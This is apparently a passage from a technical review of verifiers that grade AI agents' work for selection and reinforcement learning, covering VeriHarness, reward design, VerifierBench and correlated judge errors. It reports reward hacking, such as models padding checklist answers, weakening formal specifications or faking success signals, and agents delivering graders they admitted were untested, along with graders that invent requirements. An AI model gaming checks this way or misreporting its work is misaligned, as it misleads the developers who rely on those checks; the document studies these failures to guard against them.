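- APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in banking, law and consulting. According to Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, each simulated project contains 166 files on average, and 422 of the tasks ask for a written answer instead of a file.
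- Workspace-Bench Lite has 100 tasks in folders where many files depend on one another.
- WorkBuddy Bench contributes 200 tasks in code, office work and web pages.
- *SpreadsheetBench 2* covers business workbooks.
- JobBench has 65 tasks from 35 white-collar occupations.

Every method chose from the same ten rollouts per task. The table gives the average score over the five benchmarks, out of 100.

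| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single rollout | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority voting | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| One model call that scores all ten | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament of pairwise comparisons | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| Agent with the same access, but no protocol or skills | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, selection only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Best possible selection | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| The same agent, with revision | 50.7 | 53.1 |
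| New artifact written from the ten, without checking sources | 49.9 | 52.3 |
| VeriHarness with revision | 53.4 | 56.1 |

Selection alone added 4.4 points over a single rollout with Flash and 4.1 with Opus. Adding revision raised the gains to 6.2 and 6.4 points (the averages in the table are rounded). An agent with the same files and tools but without VeriHarness's procedure or its written advice on what to check gained about half as much from selection.

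VeriHarness's selections scored higher than those of every rival method on all five benchmarks with both models, but some margins were small. On the spreadsheets with Flash, it scored 31.5 and the plain agent scored 30.9, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of 2.4 in VeriHarness's score across three runs.

The best possible selection takes whichever rollout the benchmark's grader scored highest. VeriHarness's selection closed less than a third of the gap to it. Grading errors may account for some of that gap, because the grader has ten chances per task to pass a faulty answer, and each mistaken pass can raise the best possible selection's score. Vidgen and colleagues found that their model judge agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 individual verdicts, so this effect is probably modest on APEX-Agents.

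When a model judges the work, there is also a risk that the verifier merely learns to write what another model rates highly. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 grades Workspace-Bench Lite, so in the Opus runs the same model generated, verified and graded the work. But VeriHarness raised scores on that benchmark more with Flash (8.9 points) than with Opus (6.8). The grader for *SpreadsheetBench 2* recalculates most workbooks and compares the cells with an expert's version, so the scores depend little on a model's judgement. VeriHarness still gained 4.9 points there with Flash and 4.2 with Opus.

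The gains from selection came mostly from tasks where the rollouts disagreed. With Opus on APEX-Agents, selection scored 6.1 points above the average rollout on the 262 tasks with disputed answers, and 0.6 points above it on the 154 tasks where all ten answers matched. At least one rollout was right on 74% of disputed claims, but the most common answer was right on 47%. Voting therefore discards many correct answers that checking the source could recover. About a third of the agreed values were also wrong. The challenger often misses these errors, for reasons given in a later section.

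### What each investigator contributes

Zhang and colleagues also ran the full system, including revision, with parts removed:

| Version | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single rollout | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Resolver only | 51.5 | 54.3 |
| Challenger only | 50.0 | 52.6 |
| Both, in one shared context | 52.6 | 55.3 |
| Both, without written skills | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| Full system | 53.4 | 56.1 |

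With Opus, the resolver alone gained 4.7 points and the challenger alone gained 3.0. Together they gained less than the sum, so their contributions overlap, but each adds something the other lacks. The resolver helped most on APEX-Agents, where it gained 8.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the challenger. On the spreadsheets and JobBench, their gains were almost equal. Ten attempts at a workbook can easily share a wrong sign or unit, and comparing them with one another will not reveal the error.

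Putting both investigators in one context lowered the score by 0.8 points with each model. The difference is small, but the score fell on every benchmark. Disputed claims are easy to notice, so a single investigator may spend most of its effort on them and neglect the claims that look settled.

How well the protocol works also depends on the program that runs it. Zhang and colleagues gave the same instructions and skills to existing coding agents. The selection gain was almost unchanged with Flash, but fell from 4.1 points to 2.1 with Opus in Anthropic's Claude Code. In VeriHarness, the program opens the separate contexts and passes on the findings, whereas Claude Code receives the procedure only as text and may not follow it exactly.

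### Skills written by people and skills learned from failures

The written advice comes in 18 short files that Zhang and colleagues call skills, some with scripts attached. Six explain how to inspect a type of file, for example by showing a spreadsheet's formulas beside its stored values. Four describe what evidence should settle a disagreement, three list mistakes that all the rollouts may share, and five cover revision.

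The revision skills include advice on how graders score each kind of work, so some of VeriHarness's gain may come from presenting answers in the form that graders reward. Removing all the skills, of which the grading advice is only one part, reduced the total gain by a little over a third. The system still gained about 4 points over a single rollout with either model.

Skills seem to matter more when there is no rubric. Dücker and colleagues also gave Gandalf general guidance on banking conventions, but its F1 score hardly changed. The guidance made Gandalf stricter, so it found more unmet requirements but also wrongly rejected more that had been met. Many of Gandalf's requirements already included the expected figure, whereas VeriHarness has no rubric and must work out that a currency label or a sign needs checking.

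In a further experiment, Opus wrote its own skills. Zhang and colleagues set aside about a quarter of the tasks from APEX-Agents and *SpreadsheetBench 2* for testing. In each round, Opus read failures from the other tasks, including the grader's verdict on each item, and proposed three to five new skill libraries. The best one replaced the current library if it scored at least as well on those tasks. An automatic filter rejected libraries that contained task names or reference answers.

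Starting from an empty library, this process raised the score on the test tasks by 11.0 points on APEX-Agents and 5.7 on the spreadsheets. The learned library beat the one written by people on both. Starting from the human-written library worked even better, improving on that library's score by 6.8 points on APEX-Agents and 3.7 on the spreadsheets. On APEX-Agents, it took one round to match the score that the process took eight rounds to reach from an empty library. But the number of libraries tried per round varied, so fewer rounds doesn't necessarily mean less time or computation.

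The learned skills were usually more specific than the ones people wrote. With one of them, the verifier reads the period in a growth rate's label and checks that the formula uses the matching start and end columns. Of the 95 checks in the learned libraries, 48 were more concrete versions of human checks, 42 were new and 5 repeated human checks.

The test sets were small. The spreadsheet experiment covered only two of the benchmark's four task types, which left about 50 test tasks, so a gain of 3.7 points is about two workbooks. Zhang and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. Opus also learned from the same graders that scored the test, so the skills may partly reflect those graders' criteria. To repeat the process on a different kind of work, a developer would first need a set of graded failures.

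### Why VeriHarness cannot yet supply rewards

VeriHarness returns one artifact and a record of what it checked, but it does not give each of the ten rollouts the score that GRPO would need.

Counting the recorded defects would not give a fair score, because the investigators choose which claims to examine and stop when they expect further checks to change little. A rollout may have few recorded defects because it is good or because the investigators examined it less than the others.

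Even when a verifier has judged every claim, it is hard to combine those verdicts into one for the whole work. In *VADE* (2026), a model judge and human reviewers graded 60 answers in finance and law. They agreed on 96.7% of the individual items but on only 81.7% of the answers, because an answer passed only if every item did. Those answers had about ten items each, whereas a banking task in the study by Dücker and colleagues has about a hundred. A verifier with Gandalf's error rate would misjudge nine or ten of those. Averaging the items would reduce the effect of each mistake, but the average would again have to weight each fault by how serious it is.

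Sauron's output is closer to a usable reward because it marks each requirement as met or unmet, but someone first has to write the requirements for each training task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that VeriHarness's records could help train the generator claim by claim, but they leave this and a reliable score for whole rollouts to future work.

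## Turning verdicts into rewards, and how accurate the verifier must be

Developers use a verifier's scores in three ways, and different mistakes matter in each. In best-of-N selection, they keep only the rollout with the highest score, so the verifier must give the top score to the best rollout, or one nearly as good, but doesn't need to rank the others correctly.

Rejection fine-tuning trains a model on every rollout that scores above a threshold. If there are plenty of rollouts, the verifier mainly needs to avoid false positives, because other sound rollouts can replace any it wrongly rejects. With only a few rollouts per task, false negatives matter too, because they may leave too little data to train on.

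In reinforcement learning every score affects the update, so the verifier must rank rollouts consistently and give different scores to work of different quality. *The Verification Horizon* sets out these requirements and notes that training would stall if a verifier gave every rollout the same low score, even if it were right that all of them have flaws.

A filter also needs scores that are comparable between tasks, because it applies one threshold to all of them. A verifier that scored every bookkeeping program two points too high would let faulty ones into the training data. The same error does no harm in selection or GRPO, which compare rollouts of the same task.

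### One wrong verdict in a group of eight

Suppose a generator makes eight rollouts, of which three are sound, and the verifier gives a reward of 1 or 0. With correct verdicts, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. The last column of the table is the false negative from the first section's example, and the column before it shows a false positive in the same group:

| Rollouts | All verdicts correct | One faulty rollout accepted | One sound rollout rejected |
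|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and accepted | +1.29 (three) | +1.00 (three) | +1.73 (two) |
| Misjudged | none | +1.00 instead of −0.77 | −0.58 instead of +1.29 |
| Faulty and rejected | −0.77 (five) | −1.00 (four) | −0.58 (five) |

The two mistakes shift the misjudged rollout's advantage by similar amounts, 1.77 and 1.87. But the update still reinforces only sound work after the false negative, whereas a quarter of the positive advantage goes to faulty work after the false positive.

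The difference grows on hard tasks. If only one of the eight rollouts is sound and the verifier rejects it, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If none is sound and the verifier accepts one, that faulty rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight with pass/fail rewards, whereas correct verdicts would have left the model unchanged.

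False positives also make up more of the accepted work when success is rare. Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of sound rollouts and accepts 5% of faulty ones. If half of 1,000 rollouts are sound, it accepts 450 sound and 25 faulty ones. If only 50 are sound, it accepts 45 sound and about 48 faulty ones, so more than half of the accepted work is faulty. The verifier's error rates are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them how much of the accepted work is faulty without also knowing the generator's success rate.

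### Random errors and repeatable ones

Random errors partly cancel out over many groups. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe their average effect with one number:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is the average reward for sound work minus the average reward for faulty work. A verifier that accepts 80% of sound rollouts and 10% of faulty ones has a J of 0.7. Learning from its verdicts still goes in the right direction, but usually more slowly than with a perfect verifier. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information, and below 0 faulty work earns more on average than sound work.

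J weights both kinds of error equally, but in experiments false positives lowered scores more. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained a small coding model with random errors at J = 0.3. According to Gupta and Joshi, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, 14.6 when most were false positives, and 20.8 without errors. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), adding 10% false negatives lowered a small model's average over six benchmarks from 48.4 to 47.8, while adding 10% false positives lowered it to 46.8.

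How much verifier error training can tolerate depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with no rewards reversed. But training of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

A verifier's repeatable errors do not average out. If it never tests a second import of the same bank statement, it rewards every bookkeeping program that duplicates payments. The harm depends on whether the generator can learn to produce the error. In one controlled experiment in the survey, a grader rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The section on collusion covers how generators find such flaws. By contrast, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that ordinary gaps in a test suite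 inflated the training reward by about eight points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. That result covers only models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps.

Best-of-N selection benefits less from averaging, because it makes a single choice. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested the same damaged grader for reinforcement learning and for best-of-N selection, using school mathematics problems and a model with one billion parameters. With 10% of verdicts flipped at random, reinforcement learning kept 91% of its gain in one run and 106% in another. Selecting the best of 32 answers kept only 57% of its gain. Hard questions probably account for much of the loss. If only one answer in 32 is right, the damaged grader will also accept about three wrong ones, so the final pick from the accepted answers is a guess.

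Each of Hou's runs averaged random errors over about 20,000 verdicts. A developer whose rollouts take eight hours will collect far fewer verdicts, so random errors should do more harm on long tasks than they did in these experiments.

### Four models as evaluators

The Qwen team ran the final version of its repository evaluator, described earlier, on four models. The last column shows how well programs scoring 8 or more did on the original tests, with the number of such programs in brackets.

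| Evaluator model | Best-of-N accuracy | Average regret | Kendall's tau | Tests passed by accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | 0.052 | 0.579 | 61.5% (139) |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | 0.054 | 0.553 | 59.5% (129) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | 0.080 | 0.493 | 61.0% (133) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 0.087 | 0.420 | 61.1% (118) |

Claude Opus 4.7 was best at ranking the programs and gave the most stable results over repeated runs. The best-of-N accuracy of Qwen 3.7 Plus varied by up to ten points in either direction, about three times the gap between it and Opus in the table. Using a stronger model also reduced regret, which revising the instructions had not done.

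Qwen 3.7 Plus ranked programs much better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, yet the programs it accepted were slightly worse. The team concludes that good ranking does not guarantee good filtering. This is plausible because tau compares programs only within a task, while the same threshold applies to all tasks. But the difference of 1.6 points could easily be chance, since the two figures are based on 129 and 118 programs. At thresholds of 9 and 10, Qwen 3.7 Plus filtered better than DeepSeek.

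A higher threshold leaves fewer but better programs. Opus gave only 30 programs a score of 10, and those passed 72.1% of the tests.

### Does filtering improve the trained model?

To find out, the Qwen team wrote specifications from existing public repositories and had one of its strongest internal models build a new repository from each. Simple rules removed empty, malformed and timed-out rollouts, leaving 19,050. The same model then evaluated these, and just under half scored 8 or more. The team fine-tuned a weaker model, Qwen 3.6 Turbo, on three sets of rollouts and measured its score without network access, averaged over three runs. Before training, it scored 11.41.

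| Training data | Rollouts | Step 150 | Step 300 | Step 450 (426 for the smaller sets) | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 9,139 | 20.29 | 21.22 | 21.61 | – |
| Accepted by the evaluator | 9,139 | 19.58 | 22.43 | 23.52 | – |
| All rollouts | 19,050 | 20.78 | 23.14 | 21.15 | 24.75 |

Training on the filtered set raised the score by 1.91 points more than training on a random set of the same size. The random set alone raised it by 10.2 points, so most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model's work, whether or not the evaluator approved of it.

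Even the 1.91-point advantage is uncertain. The model trained on the filtered set was behind at step 150, and the model trained on all rollouts lost two points between steps 300 and 450 before gaining 3.6. With swings this large, one training run per set is not enough to establish a two-point advantage.

Training on the unfiltered set, which was about twice as large, gave the best result, although that run also lasted longer. The team had to generate and evaluate all 19,050 rollouts to produce the filtered set, so filtering saved only training time. The result might be different if the rejected half were worse. A weaker model can still learn a great deal from a strong generator's imperfect repositories, but a model has less to learn from its own failed rollouts.

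### Partial credit and its dangers

On hard tasks, a pass/fail reward often gives every rollout in a group zero. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, all G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. With a 5% success rate, this happens to 66% of groups of eight. *Tev* (2026), which describes training environments for long tasks, notes that groups of 16 still fail completely 44% of the time.

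Much of this failed work contains real progress. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) ran 17 models on 46 long tasks, and 62.8% of the runs completed only part of the task. A checklist can turn such progress into a reward. For command-line tasks, *T1* (2026) rewarded an agent according to how many separate checks it satisfied.

Partial scores can be useful without being precise. In *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026), pass/fail rewards left an agent worse than before training in four of five runs, while partial credit improved it in four of five. Rounding the partial scores to 0, 0.5 or 1 kept 96% of the advantage. A verifier may therefore be good enough if it can reliably tell failed, half-finished and complete work apart, even if it can't make finer distinctions.

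But an average over a checklist can hide a serious fault. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI changed the most important number in each of 38 office documents. None of the 38 grading programs failed its document, and 25 gave full marks. The other 13 caught the error in one checklist item, but averaging limited the loss to between 0.4% and 10.7% of the score.

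Shi and colleagues recommend combining scores for separate items with hard gates, which fail the whole document if a central fact is wrong. But a gate that sets the score to zero can recreate the original problem. If all eight bookkeeping programs duplicate payments, they all get zero again. A developer could instead halve the score of any program that corrupts the accounts. A program that meets four of six requirements would then get 0.33 if it duplicates payments and 0.67 if neither of its two faults corrupts the accounts. *Tev* has a related rule for tasks whose steps depend on one another. It caps the credit for each step at that of its weakest prerequisite, so a correct total calculated from a wrong table gets no credit.

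Generators can also collect partial credit without getting closer to a solution. *LongTraceRL* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about long texts, with extra reward for items on a checklist. When wrong answers could also earn this reward, the average score fell from 59.0 to 57.1. The model had learned to list names from the text that might be on the checklist. Giving the extra reward only to correct answers prevented this.

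That remedy is little use when every rollout fails, which is when partial credit is most needed. *T1* could reward unfinished work more safely because its checks examined what the agent had done, so an agent could not earn credit for creating a file just by naming it in a report. For the bookkeeping program, a verifier should likewise give credit for an import that works, not for the mere presence of a function called `import_statement`. Deng and colleagues applied the same principle to ARBITER, which earns most of its reward for a working counterexample.

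A checklist can also penalise a better route. If it awards credit for an intermediate file of converted currency amounts, a program that converts the amounts directly, without writing that file, loses the credit even if it closes the year correctly. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) addresses this in written reasoning by giving full credit for any intermediate step that later progress has made unnecessary. The approach that earns the most partial credit then also does best on the final result.

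### When a test and the agent disagree

A developer who uses both tests and an agentic verifier must decide which result to use when they disagree. Prime Intellect lets its judge overrule failed tests, but the Qwen evaluator sometimes dismissed real failures when it was allowed to do this.

Formal verification is the strongest case for letting the mechanical check determine the reward. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, George Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs together with proofs that they work. (This is a different group from the one that built Agentic Verifier.) The generator receives a formal specification. For a search function, the specification could require that the returned position contains the wanted value and that no earlier position does. A proof checker divides the specification into obligations and tries to prove that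 each holds for every possible input.

The checker's list of unproved obligations provides the partial credit. Before the attempt, the training program counts the obligations in each category. For category c, let N be that number and e the number that remain unproved. The category's score is r = (N − e) / N, with a minimum of zero, and the obligation ratio Ω is the weighted average over the categories:

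Ω = Σ w r / Σ w

When the generator writes both code and proof, conditions on the program's results have weight 1, and conditions that must hold when one function calls another have weight 0.5. Suppose a task has four conditions of the first kind and two of the second, and an attempt leaves one of each unproved. Then Ω = (1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.67.

The generator could cheat by weakening the specification, or by telling the checker to assume what it should prove. A separate audit looks for both, and its result outranks the checker's. A complete, honest proof earns a bonus of 2. Altering the specification costs 1 and forfeits the bonus, and assuming an obligation costs 3. This produces the following order:

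| Attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Complete proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes an obligation | −2 or less |

On new tasks that required both code and proof, the untrained model produced verified programs 66.1% of the time. Training with a pass/fail reward raised this to 71.0%, and training with a graded reward raised it to 93.5%. On tasks that supplied the code and required only the proof, the untrained model succeeded 67.4% of the time, and the pass/fail and graded rewards raised this to 75.2% and 76.7% respectively. The graded reward's advantage can therefore differ between tasks even when the untrained model's success rates are similar.

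A formal check verifies only what its specification covers. In another experiment, the generator had to patch a real repository and prove a small formal model of the patch. After training, 88.1% of the proofs were complete, but only 72.5% of the repository patches passed the project's hidden tests.

This suggests that a mechanical check should have as much authority as its connection to the specification justifies. In the bookkeeping program, debits must equal credits, so a verifier should not be able to excuse a difference of even one cent. A test that crashes because it expects a function called `post_entry` should have less authority. The agent should be able to overrule it by quoting the specification, as the earlier rule requires, and showing that the required behaviour works.

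Even a careful agent will make some bad exceptions when it overrules failed tests. Suppose 100 programs fail a test suite, but ten of them are sound. If the agent accepts 80% of the sound programs and 5% of the faulty ones, it accepts eight sound programs and four or five faulty ones. More than a third of its exceptions are mistakes, which become false positives in training. The developer should therefore measure how often the exceptions are right, separately from the agent's overall accuracy.

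The verifier must also be able to reject work that passes the tests, and a reproducible counterexample should be enough for it to do so. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker searched for incorrect patches that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled.

### VerifierBench: when agents write the grader

An agent can also write its checks once, as a program that grades every later attempt. This takes less compute than investigating each rollout separately, but the grader is fixed, so any mistake in it affects every attempt.

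Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, measured how well agents do this. An agent receives the instructions and environment of a task, as if it had to solve it, and writes a program that returns "pass" or "fail" for any proposed solution. Yin and colleagues then run that program on solutions the agent has never seen. The benchmark has 222 tasks: 95 on calling software tools correctly, 80 on changing the state of a simulated system, such as a bank's records, and 47 on repairing code. The hidden solutions fall into four groups:

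| Hidden solutions | Number | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 222 | Pass |
| Valid variants, from changed formatting to a different method | 1,344 | Pass |
| Ordinary errors, such as unfinished work | 2,629 | Fail |
| Attacks on the grader, such as false signs of success | 798 | Fail |

Yin and colleagues audited the original graders before using them as the standard. They ran the graders repeatedly, compared their verdicts with the intended ones, and removed individual checks to see whether any verdict changed. They discarded 45 of the original 267 tasks, 35 of them because the grader counted skipped tests as passes.

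The main score adds the percentage of sound solutions accepted to the percentage of faulty ones rejected, and subtracts 100. A grader that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Nineteen models worked in the same harness, and these are five of the results:

| Model | Score | Sound solutions accepted | Faulty solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.1 | 67.4% | 94.6% |
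| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.0 | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 53.4 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.9 | 56.8% | 96.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 10.6 | 21.1% | 89.5% |

Scores also depended on the harness. Opus 4.8 rose to 66.2 in Claude Code, the highest score in the study, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 26.2 in OpenAI's Codex.

Every model was better at rejecting faulty work than at accepting sound work. In the records of nine models, 88% to 96% of the wrong rejections came from graders that rejected every solution to their task, so some graders were much stricter than others. In separate runs with Astra, about a third of its graders rejected every solution. If the same share did so in Astra's main result, the other graders must have accepted nearly all sound solutions and about 8% of faulty ones.

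In reinforcement learning, a grader that rejects everything only removes its task from training. The 8% would harm training more, especially on tasks where the generator rarely succeeds.

Yin and colleagues traced the wrong rejections in 16 of Astra's graders to requirements that the agent had invented. In a banking task, one grader's list of permitted tools left out a harmless query. All nine sound solutions used that query, so the grader rejected them.

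The agents' own testing had not caught these mistakes. Eight of the 16 graders had passed tests that used only the kind of solution they allowed. The other eight had never accepted a complete solution during testing, and the agents admitted this in their final messages but delivered the graders anyway. More reasoning changed Astra's overall score by at most about one point, and most runs on the banking, simulated-system and code tasks used up their limit of 20 test executions.

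Scale's grading programs had the opposite weakness and were too lenient. Coding models had written 603 of them, and every one gave full marks to the reference answer. Checking for this would have eliminated most of VerifierBench's useless graders, but it cannot detect leniency, so the corrupted numbers got through. A grader therefore needs testing on faulty work as well as sound work.

### Testing a verifier before use

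An agentic verifier can invent requirements or overlook faults just as a written grader can, so it needs the same two tests. It also needs a third, because it may give different verdicts on the same work. For the bookkeeping task, a developer could start with one correct program and derive the other cases from it:

| Case | Expected verdict |
|---|---|
| The correct program | Accept |
| The same program with different function names and file layout | Accept |
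| A version that reports a skipped duplicate instead of staying silent | Accept |
| The duplicate check removed | Reject, citing the import requirement |
| The rounding correction removed | Reject, citing the year-end closing |
| An empty program whose documentation claims that all tests pass | Reject, with a score near zero |

The sound variants should differ wherever the specification leaves a choice open, because the reference program alone won't reveal whether the verifier is enforcing a requirement that isn't in the specification. Each faulty version should contain one planted fault, so that the developer can see whether the verifier found that fault or rejected the program for an unrelated reason. The developer should also check the size of the penalty. If removing the duplicate check lowers the score only from 1.00 to 0.95, the verifier has detected the fault but the reward barely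 reflects it.

A perfect result on a small test set is weak evidence that a verifier is accurate. If a verifier rejects all 20 faulty programs in a test, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 60 programs, the upper limit is about 5%. Faults planted in the same program are not fully independent cases, so a developer should also vary the tasks.

Next, the verifier should examine the same frozen program several times, each in a new session and a clean container. Scale's model judge gave three identical copies of one output scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. GRPO would magnify these small differences because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group of three, the identical copies would have advantages of −1.36, +0.34 and +1.02, and the model would learn from noise. If repeated scores vary about as much as the scores of different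 rollouts, the developer can average several runs, round the scores to fewer levels, or leave out the division, as Deng and colleagues did.

Running a verifier repeatedly will not reveal a mistake it makes every time, but testing it on work known to be good exposes the mistake immediately. Shi and colleagues found that their judge gave a perfect financial memo a score of 0.5 because the program that prepared the memo for it had left out the charts. Once a vision model described the charts, the score rose to 0.98.

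Finally, the set should include hand-checked real attempts by the generator, because natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones. The developer can use them to measure what the intended use requires: for selection, regret; for filtering, the share of accepted work that is faulty; and for reinforcement learning, the ranking within groups. The set also needs fresh attempts as training proceeds. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator, but only 17% once the generator was stronger.

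## Errors that the generator and the verifier share

A verifier can reject every planted fault in a test and still accept many of the generator's real errors. One reason is that the two models may share those errors: the generator makes a mistake, and the verifier fails to see it for the same reason. This can happen even if neither model gains anything from letting faulty work through. (Leniency that training rewards is the subject of the next section.)

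### How both models come to make the same mistake

Suppose the generator has repaired the import fault in the bookkeeping program, but both it and the verifier have taken "the same statement" in the specification to mean "the same file". The program now stores a checksum of every file it imports and skips any file it has seen before. The verifier imports the sample statement twice, finds that the total stays at 235.50 and marks the requirement as met. But when a customer downloads the same statement again, the bank writes a new time into the file. This changes the checksum, so importing the new file records every payment a second time.

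*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measures how often a model repeats a misreading when it translates programming problems into formal specifications. It compares pairs of wrong translations of the same problem into the same formal language. Both translations had exactly the same wrong meaning in 25.2% of pairs for the HumanEval+ problems and 10.1% for the LiveCodeBench problems. A second attempt by the same model therefore often confirms a misreading.

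Shared training data can lead both models to make the same error even when the specification is clear. Suppose the specification requires the program to round half a cent up. Python's built-in `round` function rounds exact halves to the nearest even digit. If both models learned from code that uses `round` for money, the generator may use it to convert invoices and the verifier may use it to calculate the expected total. The verifier would then accept a wrong total because its own total has the same error.

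The models may also overlook the same case. If neither the program nor the tests account for refunds on a bank statement, the program may record them as payments, and no test will reveal the error.

### What shared errors do to the accepted work

Suppose 30% of the generator's artifacts are faulty and the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 artifacts, 700 are sound, and the verifier accepts 630 of them. If it misses 20% of the faulty ones, it also accepts 60 of those 300, so 60 of the 690 accepted artifacts, or 8.7%, are faulty. If errors shared with the generator raise the miss rate to 60%, the verifier accepts 180 faulty artifacts, so 180 of the 810 accepted, or 22.2%, are faulty. Without a verifier, 30% would be faulty.

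A verifier can miss most of the generator's errors even if it catches most of the ones it doesn't share. Suppose it shares half of the generator's errors and misses all of those, and also misses 20% of the other half. It then misses 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of all errors. A test using planted faults that the verifier doesn't share would show a miss rate of only 20%, and the developer would expect 8.7% of accepted work to be faulty.

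One response is to add more verifiers and accept only work that all of them accept. The table continues the example and assumes that each verifier wrongly rejects 10% of sound work, independently of the others.

| Number of verifiers | Accepted work that is faulty, if misses are independent | Accepted work that is faulty, if all verifiers share half the errors | Sound artifacts rejected, out of 700 |
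|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 22.2% | 70 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 21.6% | 133 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 22.9% | 190 |
| 5 | 0.02% | 26.6% | 287 |

A second verifier catches most of the errors that the first one missed by chance. Almost all the remaining errors are shared ones, which none of the verifiers can detect. Each additional verifier still rejects some sound work, so a larger share of the accepted work contains errors.

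Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives a general theory of repeated checks with shared errors. Errors that survive one check are the ones most likely to survive the next, so each additional check catches a smaller share of the remaining errors. In one of Han's examples, half of the answers are correct, each check misses 30% of errors on average, and the correlation between misses is 0.3. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers accepted after five checks would be wrong. With the correlation included, the share is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. In a second example, where the checks also reject some correct answers, the share of accepted answers that are right peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty. Han tested the theory only on simulated data.

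The theory also gives developers a way to measure the problem. They collect faulty artifacts from their own generator and run the verifier twice on each. Let m₁ be the share of single runs that accept a faulty artifact, and m₂ the share of faulty artifacts that both runs accept. The correlation is:

ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁ × (1 − m₁))

In the bookkeeping example, m₁ is 0.60 and m₂ is 0.52, so ρ is (0.52 − 0.36) / 0.24, or 0.67. A value near zero would mean that repeated runs catch different errors. At 0.67, the developer should change the verifier instead of running it again.

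### Nine judges, about two votes

A panel of different models might seem to avoid this problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of k judges is worth this many independent votes:

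effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With k = 9 judges and an error correlation of φ = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Its majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, and when all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time.

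Kohli chose equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be defensible answers. The task also required no investigation. But the deficit persisted when Kohli changed the instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning. It also persisted on a separate task of comparing pairs of answers.

The same formula applies to repeated errors across the rollouts of one task. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that the errors of a verifier of mathematics answers had a correlation of 0.53 within a group of eight rollouts. The group therefore averaged out those errors only as well as 1.7 independent rollouts would. Errors over percentage signs were almost independent, while errors over fractions and square roots clustered strongly.

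### Judges favour models that make similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

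Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions and they would choose the same wrong option on 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 3%, so they would agree on 52% by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probabilities each model gives to every option, so it also captures how confident the models are.

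Goel and colleagues then had nine judges use only their own knowledge to mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models also tend to resemble a capable judge, which inflates that figure. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

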